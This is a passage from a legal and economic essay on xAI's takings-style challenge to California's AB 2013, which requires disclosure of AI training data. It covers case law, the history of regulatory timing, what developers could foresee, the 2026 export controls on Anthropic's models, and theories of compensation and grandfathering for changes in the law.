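The U.S. Supreme Court justices also disagreed about what Eastern could have expected. O'Connor pointed out that the old fund's own reports had warned that its trustees could cut or end benefits at any time. The first agreement to mention retired miners' health care came in 1974, nine years after Eastern had stopped mining. The dissenters relied more on how the industry had behaved. Breyer wrote that the union had accepted machines that eliminated most mining jobs in return for what miners took to be lifelong care, and quoted a coal operators' leader who said in 1953 that miners "have been promised and grown accustomed to" health benefits. Stevens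 thought that labour peace in the coalfields had depended more on an informal understanding than on written terms.

xAI cites O'Connor's opinion for the Constitution's general suspicion of retroactive laws. Four justices cannot make a binding rule, but xAI's claim avoids the main objection of the other five. Eastern had lost only money, and Breyer wrote that the Takings Clause has traditionally protected "a specific interest in physical or intellectual property". A trade secret is exactly that. If xAI can identify one, which it had not done to Judge Bernal's satisfaction, the disagreement in *Eastern* about what counts as property should not trouble it.

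The facts help xAI much less. Eastern had to pay because of jobs that ended decades before the law, in an industry it had left. xAI has to describe the training data of models it released less than a year before the law was signed, and it still makes chatbots. Breyer needed many pages to answer his question about fairness, "why Eastern?", but it is easy to explain why xAI should describe Grok's training data, since nobody else could.

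*Eastern* gives some support to the remedy xAI wants. O'Connor's group let Eastern seek an injunction without first suing the government for compensation, which xAI also hopes to do. But the law in *Eastern* made a company hand over money, so it would have been pointless to make Eastern pay and then refund the money. Compensating xAI for a lost secret would serve a purpose, although a court might struggle to work out the amount.

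In all these cases the Court cared about timing because Congress had legislated retroactively. None of them requires a legislature to act quickly when its rule covers only future conduct. A developer training a new model in 2025 knew about AB 2013, however long California had taken to pass it. If Hattingh's point about response time has legal force, it applies mostly to older models, where acting promptly limited how far back the law reached.

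### How long earlier legislatures took

By historical standards, California moved very fast. The table compares AB 2013 with three early federal laws.

| Subject | Start of the clock | Law | Interval | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers | Robert Fulton's *Clermont* on the Hudson, 1807 | Steamboat Act, July 1838 | About 31 years | The *Moselle* explosion in April 1838 |
| Food adulteration | First general bill in Congress, 1879 | Pure Food and Drug Act, June 1906 | 27 years | Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* |
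| Aviation | The Wright brothers' first flight, December 1903 | Air Commerce Act, May 1926 | 22 years | Requests from the industry itself |
| AI training data | Release of ChatGPT, November 2022 | AB 2013, September 2024 | 22 months | Worries about bias, privacy and copyright |

All four boilers of the steamboat *Moselle* exploded at once as it left a dock near Cincinnati, and about 150 of its passengers died or went missing. Congress passed its first steamboat safety law within three months. The law did not exempt existing boats, and it gave their owners only until October to get a new licence. But it was too vague to work well. It required "suitable" lifeboats, for instance, and left each inspector to decide what counted as safe. In 1852, Congress passed a much more detailed law 33 days after a fire on the *Henry Clay* killed at least 70 people. It did not create a central inspection service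 until 1871.

Around a hundred federal food bills failed before Sinclair's novel about Chicago's meatpacking plants came out in February 1906, and two laws followed that June. A food manufacturer in 1900 could easily have known that Congress was considering regulation and still concluded that it would never act. Aircraft manufacturers and airlines lobbied for federal rules because nervous passengers and insurers were holding their business back, so they had little ground to complain when regulation arrived.

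These intervals depend heavily on the starting date. OpenAI was selling access to GPT-3, an earlier text generator, in 2020, about four years before AB 2013. The older laws were also mostly responses to danger. Congress took three decades to regulate exploding boilers, but that doesn't show that three decades is a reasonable time.

The history could even help xAI. A developer in 2023 who looked at steamboats, food and aircraft would have guessed that detailed rules were many years away. In the much more recent case of e-cigarettes, the FDA issued its final rule nine years after they reached the United States. Even if a legislature deserves credit for acting unusually fast, its action may be harder to anticipate.

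Calendar time is also a poor measure of how much a company has at stake. xAI released four generations of Grok in 20 months, and the gaps between them shrank from nine months to five. A frontier AI developer can build and replace several products in the time an early aircraft maker needed for one, so 22 months may have allowed considerable reliance.

### Whether ignorance excuses delay

Legislatures often have good reason to be slow, because they do not yet understand what they are regulating. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, it is easy to change course, but nobody knows enough about the technology's effects to choose a better one. By the time the effects are clear, factories, habits and other technologies depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Writers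 on technology policy call this the Collingridge dilemma.

A related worry, the "pacing problem", is that technology moves faster than law. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, use it to argue against both regulating AI heavily now and waiting until the danger is obvious. They think governments predict technology badly, and give the example of a 1992 American law on home audio recording that the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete. Bad rules are also hard to repeal. But governments need years to hire experts and build institutions, so Winter and Bullock want them to spend lavishly now on becoming able to regulate well.

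If they are right, the dilemma is a decent reason to delay detailed rules about how developers build models, but a poor one for not gathering information. The steamboat history fits this. Congress had little idea how to prevent explosions in the 1820s, so the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to experiment on boilers, and the institute reported in 1836. Ignorance was then a much weaker reason for waiting, yet Congress didn't pass a law until after the *Moselle* exploded.

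AB 2013 appears to be a way to gather information. Oakland Privacy, a group that supported the bill, told the Assembly committee that disclosure could inform later decisions about which uses of data the law should forbid. Those decisions will become harder to carry out as developers train more models on the data. The committee's staff noted that a developer cannot remove particular data from a trained model without retraining it from scratch, and cited an estimate that GPT-4 took four to seven months to train. A legislature that learned about a harmful dataset in 2024 could act before developers had built several more generations of models on it.

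However, AB 2013 informs the legislature through public disclosure, which also informs xAI's rivals. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to reverse if they turn out badly, and nobody can reverse the publication of a secret. A confidential report to a regulator would have given California at least as much information and let it decide later whether to publish. Hattingh accepts that this kind of controlled disclosure could plausibly serve some of the public's interest, though it would be less useful to a consumer comparing two chatbots or a journalist looking for bias.

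The dilemma also does not justify retroactive rules. A legislature that needed time to learn can apply what it learned to the next model. It needs a further reason to cover models already released, such as the number of people who still use them.

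## What AI developers knew about coming regulation when they invested

xAI says it had no notice in 2023 that a state might make it publish information about its training data. This is partly a claim of fact, and the public record can test it. What a developer could have read before it spent its money counts for much more than anything that happened later. By the spring of 2023 several leading developers were asking governments to regulate AI for safety. Warnings of a training-data rule were much rarer, but the clearest one came seven weeks after Elon Musk incorporated xAI.

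### Developers who asked for regulation

Musk had called for AI regulation long before he founded xAI. In July 2017 he told a meeting of US state governors that governments needed to be "proactive in regulation instead of reactive" about AI. He incorporated xAI on 9 March 2023. That month he signed an open letter, dated 22 March, asking AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. If they would not, the signatories wrote, "governments should step in and institute a moratorium". They also wanted new regulatory authorities, audits and liability for harm. In a Fox News interview on 17 April, Musk announced that he would build a rival to ChatGPT and said an AI regulator should learn about the technology, consult the industry and then propose rules.

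Musk continued to support AI regulation after founding xAI. In September 2023, after a closed meeting at the US Senate, he told reporters that AI needed a referee. On 26 August 2024, when xAI had products that regulation could affect, he wrote that "California should probably pass the SB 1047 AI safety bill" and said he had advocated regulating AI for over twenty years. California's Senate passed AB 2013 the same day.

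None of this proves that Musk expected to get what he asked for. In 2018 he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that he had tried for years to persuade people to regulate AI and that nobody had listened. He also said that regulation normally comes after a technology has hurt people, there has been an outcry, and committees have spent years on the problem. A founder who believed that could have thought in early 2023 that regulation was necessary but still a long way off. But xAI would have trouble persuading a judge that legislators' interest in AI surprised its founder.

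Other developers said similar things. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023 that "regulatory intervention by governments will be critical", and proposed an agency to license the most capable models. In July, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argued that self-regulation would probably not be enough and that "government intervention will be needed". Its 24 authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, so specialists at xAI's main competitors were already working out what the rules might be. The paper doesn't show that those companies wanted rules, because a note in it states that authors need not endorse every claim and that their employers endorse none of them.

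### Safety rules and training-data rules

Almost all of these people worried about dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a weapon. A government can test, audit or license a model without making its developer publish anything about the data. When they wanted developers to disclose information, they usually meant to the government. Anderljung and colleagues proposed disclosure so that regulators could see how developers build frontier models. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to federal officials on any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. According to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, no model on the market had exceeded that threshold at the time, and xAI's Grok 3 was the first to do so, in February 2025.

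The table separates the two kinds of warning.

| Date | Event | Safety rules | Publishing facts about training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the AI Act | Yes | No, only records for regulators |
| 22 March 2023 | Open letter on pausing AI | Yes | No |
| 27 April 2023 | Members of the European Parliament reach a deal on generative AI | Yes | Yes, for copyrighted material |
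| 16 May 2023 | Altman testifies to the Senate | Yes | No |
| 14 June 2023 | The full European Parliament adopts its version of the AI Act | Yes | Yes, for copyrighted material |
| July 2023 | Anderljung and colleagues publish their paper | Yes | No, disclosure to regulators |
| 30 October 2023 | Biden's executive order | Yes | No, reports to the government |
| 22 December 2023 | AI Foundation Model Transparency Act introduced in Congress | Partly | Yes |
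| 31 January 2024 | AB 2013 introduced in California | No | Yes |
| 7 February 2024 | SB 1047 introduced in California | Yes | No |

The European entries are the strongest evidence against xAI's claim that it had no notice. The Commission's 2021 proposal would have required suppliers of high-risk systems to record where their training data came from and how they had cleaned it. Those requirements are similar to some of AB 2013's topics, but the records were for regulators, who would have had to protect trade secrets. In 2023 the Parliament went further, voting to make developers of generative AI publish a "sufficiently detailed summary of the use of training data protected under copyright law".

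On 24 May 2023 Sam Altman said in London that OpenAI might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the AI Act, and he withdrew the remark two days later. So by mid-June a developer that followed the industry's press knew that the European Parliament wanted companies like it to publish summaries of their training data. At that point xAI had not yet released a model, and California's AB 2013 would not be introduced for another seven months.

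How much this helps California is open to argument. The European text covered only copyrighted material, and it was not yet law. In *Stolfi*, Judge Koh relied on disclosure laws that other American states had already passed, which are stronger evidence than a vote in Strasbourg. The final AI Act also calls for summaries that take account of trade secrets, so a developer watching Europe might have expected a rule that did not make it reveal its trade secrets. Even so, after June 2023 a well-informed developer could not rule out a requirement to publish information about its training data. xAI can therefore plausibly claim to have had no warning for just over three months after its incorporation, rather than nearly eleven.

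American legislators were slower. The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, which Representatives Anna Eshoo and Don Beyer introduced in December 2023, would have directed the Federal Trade Commission to set standards for what developers disclose about their training data, but it never came to a vote. California's SB 1047 slightly supports xAI's position. As introduced in February 2024, the bill would have required developers to give their safety plans to a state agency. Amendments that August added a duty to publish the plans, but let developers redact trade secrets first. A developer comparing SB 1047 with AB 2013, another California bill, at the end of that month would have seen that only AB 2013 required publication without such an exemption.

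Most of xAI's outside money seems to have arrived after these warnings. On 5 December 2023, xAI told the Securities and Exchange Commission that it had sold about $135 million of a planned $1 billion in shares. It announced a $6 billion funding round on 26 May 2024, six days after California's Assembly passed AB 2013, and another $6 billion that December, when the bill was already law. These sums may leave out money that Musk put in himself. But a court that takes the words "investment-backed" seriously would notice how little of the investment came before the European vote.

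### Washington's promise of a light touch

From 2025 the federal government gave developers reasons to expect fewer rules. Donald Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January. On 22 May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed that moratorium on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. On 11 December Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws, including any that unconstitutionally compel developers to disclose information. xAI sued California on 29 December.

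All of this came too late to influence what xAI expected in 2023 and could only matter for later spending, such as the money xAI put into Grok-4. For the forty days between the House and Senate votes, a developer had some reason to hope that AB 2013 would never take effect. But a bill that would suspend a duty deserves no more weight than a bill that would impose one, and AB 2013 was already law. The December order could not repeal a state law either. Federal legislation may also turn out similar to the state laws. Maldonado reports that a bipartisan House draft, the Great American AI Act, defines frontier models the same way California does.

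One argument for letting investors rely on political promises is fairness. Politicians who promise light regulation usually want companies to invest because of it, so a company that does has some reason to feel misled if the government then changes course. The short-term rental investors in Jersey City made much the same argument, and lost because the city had encouraged them without guaranteeing anything. xAI's position is weaker, because the encouragement came from the federal government and the rule came from California, which had promised nothing.

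xAI's current owner has told its own investors not to count on political favour. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and then prepared to sell shares to the public. In SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended version of the document a company must file before such a sale, it warns that how favourable its regulatory environment is "may be affected by which political party controls the presidency". The favour did not even last through one presidency.

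### The June 2026 export controls

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order under which developers could volunteer to let federal agencies examine their models for up to thirty days before release. *Artificial Intelligence, Semiconductors, and the New Politics of Technology* (Lopez 2026) notes that the order excluded licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department required licences for two of Anthropic's models.

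Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June and barred every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic turned both models off for everyone because it could not exclude only foreign nationals at short notice. It believed the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, and said other public models could find the same software flaws. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive. In ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), the Associated Press called the controls the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to the most advanced models. Anthropic had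 released Fable widely that week.

The Commerce Department let a group of trusted partners use Mythos again on 26 June and withdrew the controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and to work with the government on protocols for future models. According to techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, the department reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances changed.

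An investor who took the 2 June order as an assurance was wrong within ten days. That does not make the investor unreasonable, since reasonable predictions often fail and hindsight makes such failures look obvious. The cloud-computing analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that anyone betting on these companies should have seen government intervention coming. He also predicted that Anthropic and the administration would reconcile within 48 hours, but they took two weeks. The episode does show that the administration did not treat its light-touch policy as a commitment.

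Companies had a better basis for relying on the Commerce Department's advisory opinions than on a presidential order. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department's export-control bureau had said that giving someone remote access to cloud software was not an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says that industry relied widely on these opinions, which were still on the bureau's website when the department treated remote access to Anthropic's models as an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it had none.

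These official written opinions addressed the exact question, so they come closer to an assurance than anything xAI can cite from California. They still fall short of the statutory guarantee the EPA gave Monsanto, which covered information the company handed over. An advisory opinion records how an agency interprets the law, and agencies sometimes change their interpretations. The Anthropic customer that sued over the controls, a company with employees in Canada, argued that the department had exceeded its powers under the statute, an argument that does not depend on anyone's expectations.

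Much of the criticism was about procedure. On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to the Commerce Secretary to ask what criteria the department had used and what guidance other developers could rely on (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the export-control bureau, later told a House committee that no other agency had conducted a review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026).

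Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent and fair statutory process, but that this order did not meet that standard. So although Anthropic had publicly supported roughly this kind of power, it could still reasonably say that it had not expected to lose two products on a Friday evening. xAI can similarly argue that Musk's support for AI safety laws did not mean agreeing to publish the company's secrets. The comparison is limited because Anthropic got its customers back, while xAI could not make its secrets confidential again after publishing them.

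### What companies told their investors

American securities law requires a company that sells shares to the public to list the main risks to its business. SpaceX's first public filing came in May 2026, and MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026) summarised its warnings about AI regulation. The amended version from June has several passages that bear on xAI's claim:

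- SpaceX names the EU's AI Act and the frontier AI laws of California and New York as examples of AI regulation. AB 2013 is not among the examples, although xAI was then fighting it in the Ninth Circuit.
- It lists "data disclosure" among the subjects on which governments are applying, or considering applying, rules to AI.
- It warns that hackers, thieves or employees could expose its trade secrets, but that warning does not mention laws that compel publication.
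- It says that it cannot predict how legislatures will change intellectual property law.

California could argue that a company unable to predict changes in intellectual property law should not have counted on there being none. xAI could reply that even in 2026, when a team of lawyers was trying to identify every risk, its parent company described theft as the way to lose a secret. Neither argument deserves much weight, because companies have strong reasons to warn investors about everything. Risk factors inform investors and also shield the company from later liability (Wang 2026).

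SpaceX warns about solar flares in its filing. Anthropic's filing, published in October 2026, contains 93 pages of risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that these include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A company that lists regulation among such risks knows that regulation is possible, but may not think it likely. The filings therefore support only the weakest of the three readings of foreseeability, that nobody could rule regulation out.

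A specific warning is better evidence of what a company foresaw than a general one, provided the company wrote it before the event. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that its views on safety could bring "disproportionate regulatory action". By October that was hardly a prediction, since Anthropic had already experienced the June controls. The confidential draft that Anthropic (2026) submitted to the SEC on 1 June, eleven days before the controls, would be much better evidence.

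Investors also cannot safely conclude that a risk is absent just because a company has not mentioned it. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026) reports that a shareholder group complained to the SEC about details missing from SpaceX's filing, including the departure of xAI's co-founders.

The filings matter most for people who invested after reading them. SpaceX raised $75 billion when it listed on 12 June 2026, the same day Anthropic received its letter. Anyone who bought those shares had written notice that AI laws were multiplying and might raise xAI's costs. But a warning from 2026 is not evidence of what xAI knew when it was a new private company. The notice it sent the SEC in December 2023 was a short standard form with no section for risks.

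Companies that raise money privately often give investors a confidential document listing the risks, and a court could order xAI to produce any that it used in 2023. If that document mentioned rules on training data, California would have direct proof that xAI knew such rules were possible. An omission would help xAI less than a mention would help California, because the test is what a reasonable developer could expect, and the European Parliament had voted in public.

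## Who should bear the loss when the rules change

Even if a court learned from xAI's 2023 papers exactly how likely the company thought a disclosure rule was, that would not settle who should bear the loss when the rule arrived. The legal tests do not settle this either, because they depend partly on expectations that the law itself creates. When a new rule makes an earlier investment less valuable, the loss falls either on the investor or on someone else, usually the taxpayer. Economists mostly ask which arrangement leads to better investments, while philosophers ask when an investor has a fair complaint.

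### Legal change as a business risk

Louis Kaplow's *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (1986) makes the best-known economic argument against compensation, which is that uncertainty about what the government will do is much like any other uncertainty. An AI developer can lose money because a rival builds a better model, because chips become more expensive, or because a legislature passes a law. Nobody expects the state to pay for the first two, and Kaplow saw little economic reason to treat the third differently.

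In *Transition Policy*, Kaplow (2003) compares the risk of new rules to the risk of floods. People should build less on a flood plain than elsewhere, because a flood may destroy what they build. If the government promises to cover flood damage, owners keep the profits from dry years and pass the losses to taxpayers, so they build too much. Kaplow thinks a promise to compensate companies for new rules works the same way. If a product may turn out to be dangerous, companies should make less of it, but they will only if they expect to bear the loss from a ban.

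In an invented example, a developer can spend 100 on one of two projects. The first relies on a secret data source and returns 150 if no disclosure rule arrives and 80 if one does. The second uses well-known sources and returns 115 either way. If the chance of the rule is *p*, the secret project returns 150 − 70*p* on average, which equals 115 when *p* is 50 per cent. The developer should choose the second project if the rule is more likely than that. The table shows what the secret project is worth to the developer under three compensation policies.

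| Chance of the rule | No compensation | Half the loss covered | Full compensation | The alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 143 | 146.5 | 150 | 115 |
| 50% | 115 | 132.5 | 150 | 115 |
| 60% | 108 | 129 | 150 | 115 |
| 100% | 80 | 115 | 150 | 115 |

If the rule has a 60 per cent chance of being adopted, the secret project is worth 108, which is 7 less than the alternative. But a developer promised full compensation still values the secret project at 150 and chooses it, leaving taxpayers with a 60 per cent chance of paying 70. Covering only half the loss doesn't help in this example, because the developer still prefers the secret project unless the rule is certain.

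Compensation distorts investment less when the rule seems unlikely. A developer that sees a 10 per cent chance of the rule will choose the secret project whether or not it is promised compensation, although the promise might lead it to overspend on the project. Kaplow's argument is therefore strongest against compensating investors who thought a rule like AB 2013 was likely, and there is little evidence that anyone thought so in spring 2023.

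Kaplow is concerned with how compensation affects future investors. Paying xAI now could not change what it did in 2023, but if a government says it will not pay and then repeatedly does, companies will stop believing it.

Kaplow also points out that people who want compensation for losses rarely offer to give up their gains. A developer that invests before the rules are clear profits if they never come, so if it also receives compensation when they do come, it cannot lose either way. AB 2013 also brings xAI some gains, since its rivals have to publish summaries too.

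### When one company's loss is another's gain

The example assumes that what the developer earns equals what the project is worth to society. The assumption is reasonable for Kaplow's dangerous product, because the danger that leads to a ban makes the product less valuable to everyone. It is much less reasonable for a disclosure rule. If xAI has to name an unusual source of legal documents, the documents are as useful as before, but xAI loses its lead and rivals that can now use the same source gain.

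Suppose that rivals and users gain 60 of the 70 that the developer loses under the rule. The secret project is then worth 140 to society under the rule, instead of 80. With a 60 per cent chance of the rule, its average value to society is 144, far more than the alternative. A developer without compensation still expects only 108 and picks the alternative, so a promise to compensate the developer would improve the decision by keeping society from losing the better project.

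The assumption can also fail in the other direction. Suppose the secret source is a collection of personal records that people never agreed to share, and using the records costs those people 50. The project is then worth at most 100 to society, which is less than the alternative, even if no rule is ever adopted. Compensation would encourage an investment that a legislature should want to prevent.

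The economic case for making developers bear the loss depends on what they were keeping secret. A developer that expects to describe its data publicly has a reason to avoid sources it would be embarrassed to name, but it also has less reason to search for good sources that nobody else has found. AB 2013 probably has both effects, and it is hard to say which is larger.

Kaplow also assumes, as he acknowledges, that the new rule is a good one. If it is bad, relief that weakens its effect may be useful. He thinks his argument still mostly holds if governments are right more often than not. That won't do much to reassure someone who believes AB 2013 tells consumers almost nothing.

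### Rules that arrive after the money is spent

Once the developer in the example has spent its 100, it will continue the secret project even under the rule, because a return of 80 is better than nothing. The legislature sees no companies leave, so it may conclude that the rule did no harm. The legislature could even take most of the remaining 80, and the developer would still continue. But a developer that expected this would not have invested in the first place.

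The extreme case is a capital levy, in which a government seizes existing wealth once and promises never to do it again. In theory this tax is very efficient, because nobody can undo investments already made. But, as Kaplow says, investors stop trusting a government that does this, and the lost investment probably costs more than the levy raised.

He distinguishes the two cases by asking whether it is good for people to anticipate the measure. Companies that expect a ban on dangerous products make fewer of them, as the government wants, but companies that expect a levy on all capital stop investing, which the government does not want. AB 2013 looks more like the ban, since California collects no money from it and loses nothing if developers prepare. But for a developer whose only secret is a clever and harmless choice of data, the law has some of the effect of a levy.

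Opportunism is a more serious worry when the government asked for the investment. *Tax Transitions, Opportunistic Retroactivity* argues that when Congress designs a tax break to get people to invest in something useful, the best policy is probably full grandfathering, or exempting existing investments from the change, because such a tax break resembles a contract. California did not make a comparable offer to xAI.

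If companies know that they will keep the benefit of a favourable rule, or be compensated, when a later government repeals it, they have more reason to lobby for such rules. A government could also use such guarantees to make its policies very expensive for its successors to reverse.

### The cost of leaving losers unpaid

Nineteen years before Kaplow's article, the Harvard law professor Frank Michelman had explained why losses from government action might differ from losses to floods. He asked his readers to compare three quantities:

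- Efficiency gains are what the winners would pay to have a measure, minus what the losers would demand for accepting it.
- Settlement costs are the time and money it takes to work out compensation, both for the people who claim and for everyone with a similar claim.
- Demoralization costs are the distress that losers and their sympathisers feel when they learn that nobody will compensate them, plus the production that society loses because they, or others watching, work and invest less.

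Michelman concluded that the government should drop a measure if its settlement costs and demoralization costs are both higher than its efficiency gains. Otherwise, the government should pay compensation whenever settlement costs are lower than demoralization costs. Suppose a rule would bring gains of 100 and demoralization costs of 40. If settlement would cost 25, the government should adopt the rule and pay. If settlement would cost 60, it should adopt the rule without paying.

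This argument only helps investors if an uncompensated loss caused by a legislature is more demoralizing than one caused by bad luck. Michelman suggested that people can get used to random misfortune, but stay anxious when a majority can decide to exploit them and may do so again. He recognised that this was a psychological assumption. According to Harvard's *Legal Theory*, several younger scholars objected in the 1980s that he should not have counted the lost investment at all, because owners who are sure of compensation invest too much. Both sides may be right, since investors can be too afraid of the government or too sure of compensation. The remedy depends on which problem a place has.

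Several of Michelman's considerations count against paying AI developers in general. Settlement would be expensive, because someone would have to value the secrets of every company that the law covers. The burden also brings a benefit, as when a zoning rule restricts every house on a street and protects each owner from the neighbours. And people have less reason to feel exploited if they had enough influence to win concessions. The AI industry did not stop AB 2013, but after it complained, legislators required a "high-level" summary instead of detailed descriptions.

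Other considerations favour an individual developer. Michelman thought the claim to compensation was stronger when the loss was large, unusual and easy to measure, and when the benefits of the rule were doubtful. A small company with one exceptional data source might meet those conditions. It would gain little from reading its rivals' summaries and could lose most of what it had.

Michelman also considered investors who had been warned. Someone who buys scenic land while the public is debating a ban on building there should pay less for it. If the ban comes, the buyer has no better claim to compensation than the holder of a losing lottery ticket. The investors who gave xAI $6 billion in May 2024 were in a similar position, since the California Assembly had just passed AB 2013 and they could have asked for a lower price. The money xAI spent in its first weeks is different, because xAI had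 hardly any sign of this particular rule then.

A very broad warning should count for less than a narrow one. Michelman thought a state could announce that private claims to something specific, such as navigable rivers or liquor licences, were never secure, and people would still invest confidently elsewhere. An announcement that no land was secure might ruin investment generally. The warning "Governments may regulate AI" is closer to the second kind, because it covers everything an AI developer might do.

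He also distinguished between knowing that an action will affect someone in some way and knowing that it will upset an expectation someone already holds. A brickmaker who builds a kiln in empty country takes nothing from anyone, even if houses arrive later. One who builds beside existing houses has a much weaker complaint when the town closes the kiln. A developer that found a neglected public archive is like the first brickmaker, but one that copied work whose authors were already objecting is like the second, and should have expected them to demand at least to be told.

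### Risks that nobody will insure

Investors who dislike risk can often reduce it without the government's help by buying insurance or, more commonly, owning small stakes in many companies. Kaplow relies heavily on this point because most rules fall on large companies whose shareholders have spread their money. He also claims that government relief makes things worse even where private insurance makes people careless, a result he derived from a formal model in *Government Relief for Risk Associated with Government Action* (1992).

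Insurance against a training-data law is hard to imagine, however. To set a price, an insurer would need to know what the developer's secret was and how much it was worth. The developer would know far more about both, so the companies with the most to lose would be the most eager to buy. Economists call this adverse selection, and it can destroy an insurance market. Kaplow thinks it is rare for legal risks, because a rule usually affects a whole industry alike, except when companies know hidden facts about their own products. AI developers seem to fit that exception.

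Many people also underestimate risks such as floods, and developers may have been just as wrong about the risk of regulation. Kaplow accepts that relief does less harm in such cases, but he would rather require people to buy properly priced insurance, because the premium would still discourage the riskiest investments. Without a market price for the risk of a disclosure law, a state would have to guess the premium.

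The case for relief is strongest for a founder whose savings are all in one small company. It is weak for xAI, because most of its early backers could afford to lose their investment and its current owner's public shareholders can hold other shares.

*Uncompensated Takings* describes prominent scholars who extend the insurance argument to land and would end compensation even when the government seizes it, leaving owners to insure themselves. Kaplow's analysis of investment partly supports this, since a landowner who expects full payment has no reason to avoid building in the path of a future highway. But he does not simply recommend ending compensation, partly because a government that never had to pay could target individuals it disliked. That risk is a good reason to compensate a homeowner but a much weaker reason to compensate xAI, because AB 2013 covers all developers of generative AI,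 with exemptions for only a few uses.

### When existing products should be exempt

In *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering* (2008), Steven Shavell argues that existing products sometimes deserve an exemption because making people replace what they already have can be wasteful, a reason that has nothing to do with expectations.

In one of his examples, a company has a safety device that leaves a 7 per cent risk of a $700,000 accident, or $49,000 of harm on average. A better device would cut the risk to 5 per cent, which would reduce the average harm by $14,000, but it would cost $20,000. The company should therefore keep the old device, while a company that has no device yet should buy the better one. The law should require the better device of newcomers and exempt the existing company.

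The argument for exempting an existing company depends on the company having taken an earlier precaution that still does some good. If there was no earlier rule and the company did nothing, a new requirement brings the full benefit, and the argument mostly disappears. It applies again if compliance costs more for an old product than for a new one. For instance, a factory without a smoke filter may need rebuilding to fit one, while the designer of a new factory can leave space for it.

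Grok-1 is like the factory without a filter, because xAI had no earlier disclosure duty. Covering an old model costs more mainly because the developer has to reconstruct records that nobody kept. That supports a modest concession, such as the clause in an earlier draft of AB 2013 that limited disclosure to information reasonably available to the developer. It does not obviously support a complete exemption.

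Shavell would also end an exemption when compliance becomes cheap. A homeowner can bring old wiring up to standard at little extra cost during a renovation, when the walls are already open. The equivalent for a model is retraining, when the developer is already handling the data. California could have exempted old models until their developers substantially updated them. Shavell criticizes exemptions without a time limit, citing old American power plants that were still polluting decades later. An unlimited exemption would matter less for chatbots, since developers replace them quickly, but it could let a developer keep a dataset secret for as long as it used the dataset only in exempt models.

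Shavell disagrees with Kaplow about how often exemptions are useful. Kaplow objects that a promise of exemption can make companies careless about the future. Shavell accepts this objection where companies pay for all the harm they cause, since they can then decide for themselves whether an upgrade is worthwhile. Where the law dictates precautions, he thinks the objection fails because regulators already control what companies do today.

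That reply does not answer Kaplow's objection in an unregulated industry. In 2023, no regulator controlled AI developers' choice of data or told them what records to keep. If they had known that California would exempt every model released before its law, they would have had less reason to keep records and more reason to release models quickly.

Kaplow even supports retroactive rules in some cases. If a regulator discovers that a product was always harmful, he would hold the company responsible for the earlier harm too, because expecting this gives companies a reason to look for dangers early. He would not do so if the harm arose only because circumstances changed. A hidden bias in a 2022 model would be a harm that was there from the start. But AB 2013 makes developers describe their old data whether or not it harmed anyone, so Kaplow's argument justifies only part of the law's retroactive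 reach.

### Whether early investors have a moral claim

Efficiency may not be the only thing that matters. Philosophers use the term "legitimate expectation" for an expectation that others have a duty to respect, or to compensate the holder for if they don't, and they disagree about what makes one legitimate.

Jeremy Bentham, the English utilitarian, thought the law should protect the expectations it creates. Alexander Brown explains in *A Theory of Legitimate Expectations* that Bentham wanted property owners to suffer "no check, no shock, no derangement" to what the law had led them to expect. On this view, new laws should change only future entitlements. He also gave disappointment extra weight, because losing something you counted on hurts more than missing a gain you never expected.

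On this view, an investor who knew the law was unsettled has a weaker claim, since being partly prepared for a loss makes it less disappointing. Oddly, this means that of two developers with the same secrets, the one that never followed the news would have the stronger claim. It is also unclear how much disappointment a company can suffer. Its shareholders can feel some, but not much if they own small stakes in many companies.

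Brown argues that an expectation about what a government agency will do is legitimate only if the agency was responsible for creating it, at a time when the agency had power over the matter. A basis in law is not enough. The agency could create the expectation deliberately, by giving an assurance, or negligently, by letting people rely on a practice it knew was about to change. If it merely allowed someone a benefit in the past and raised hopes by accident, Brown recognises only an expectation about procedure, such as a chance to be heard. On his account, a government that took reasonable steps to warn people that the law might change is not responsible for the expectations of those who ignored the warning.

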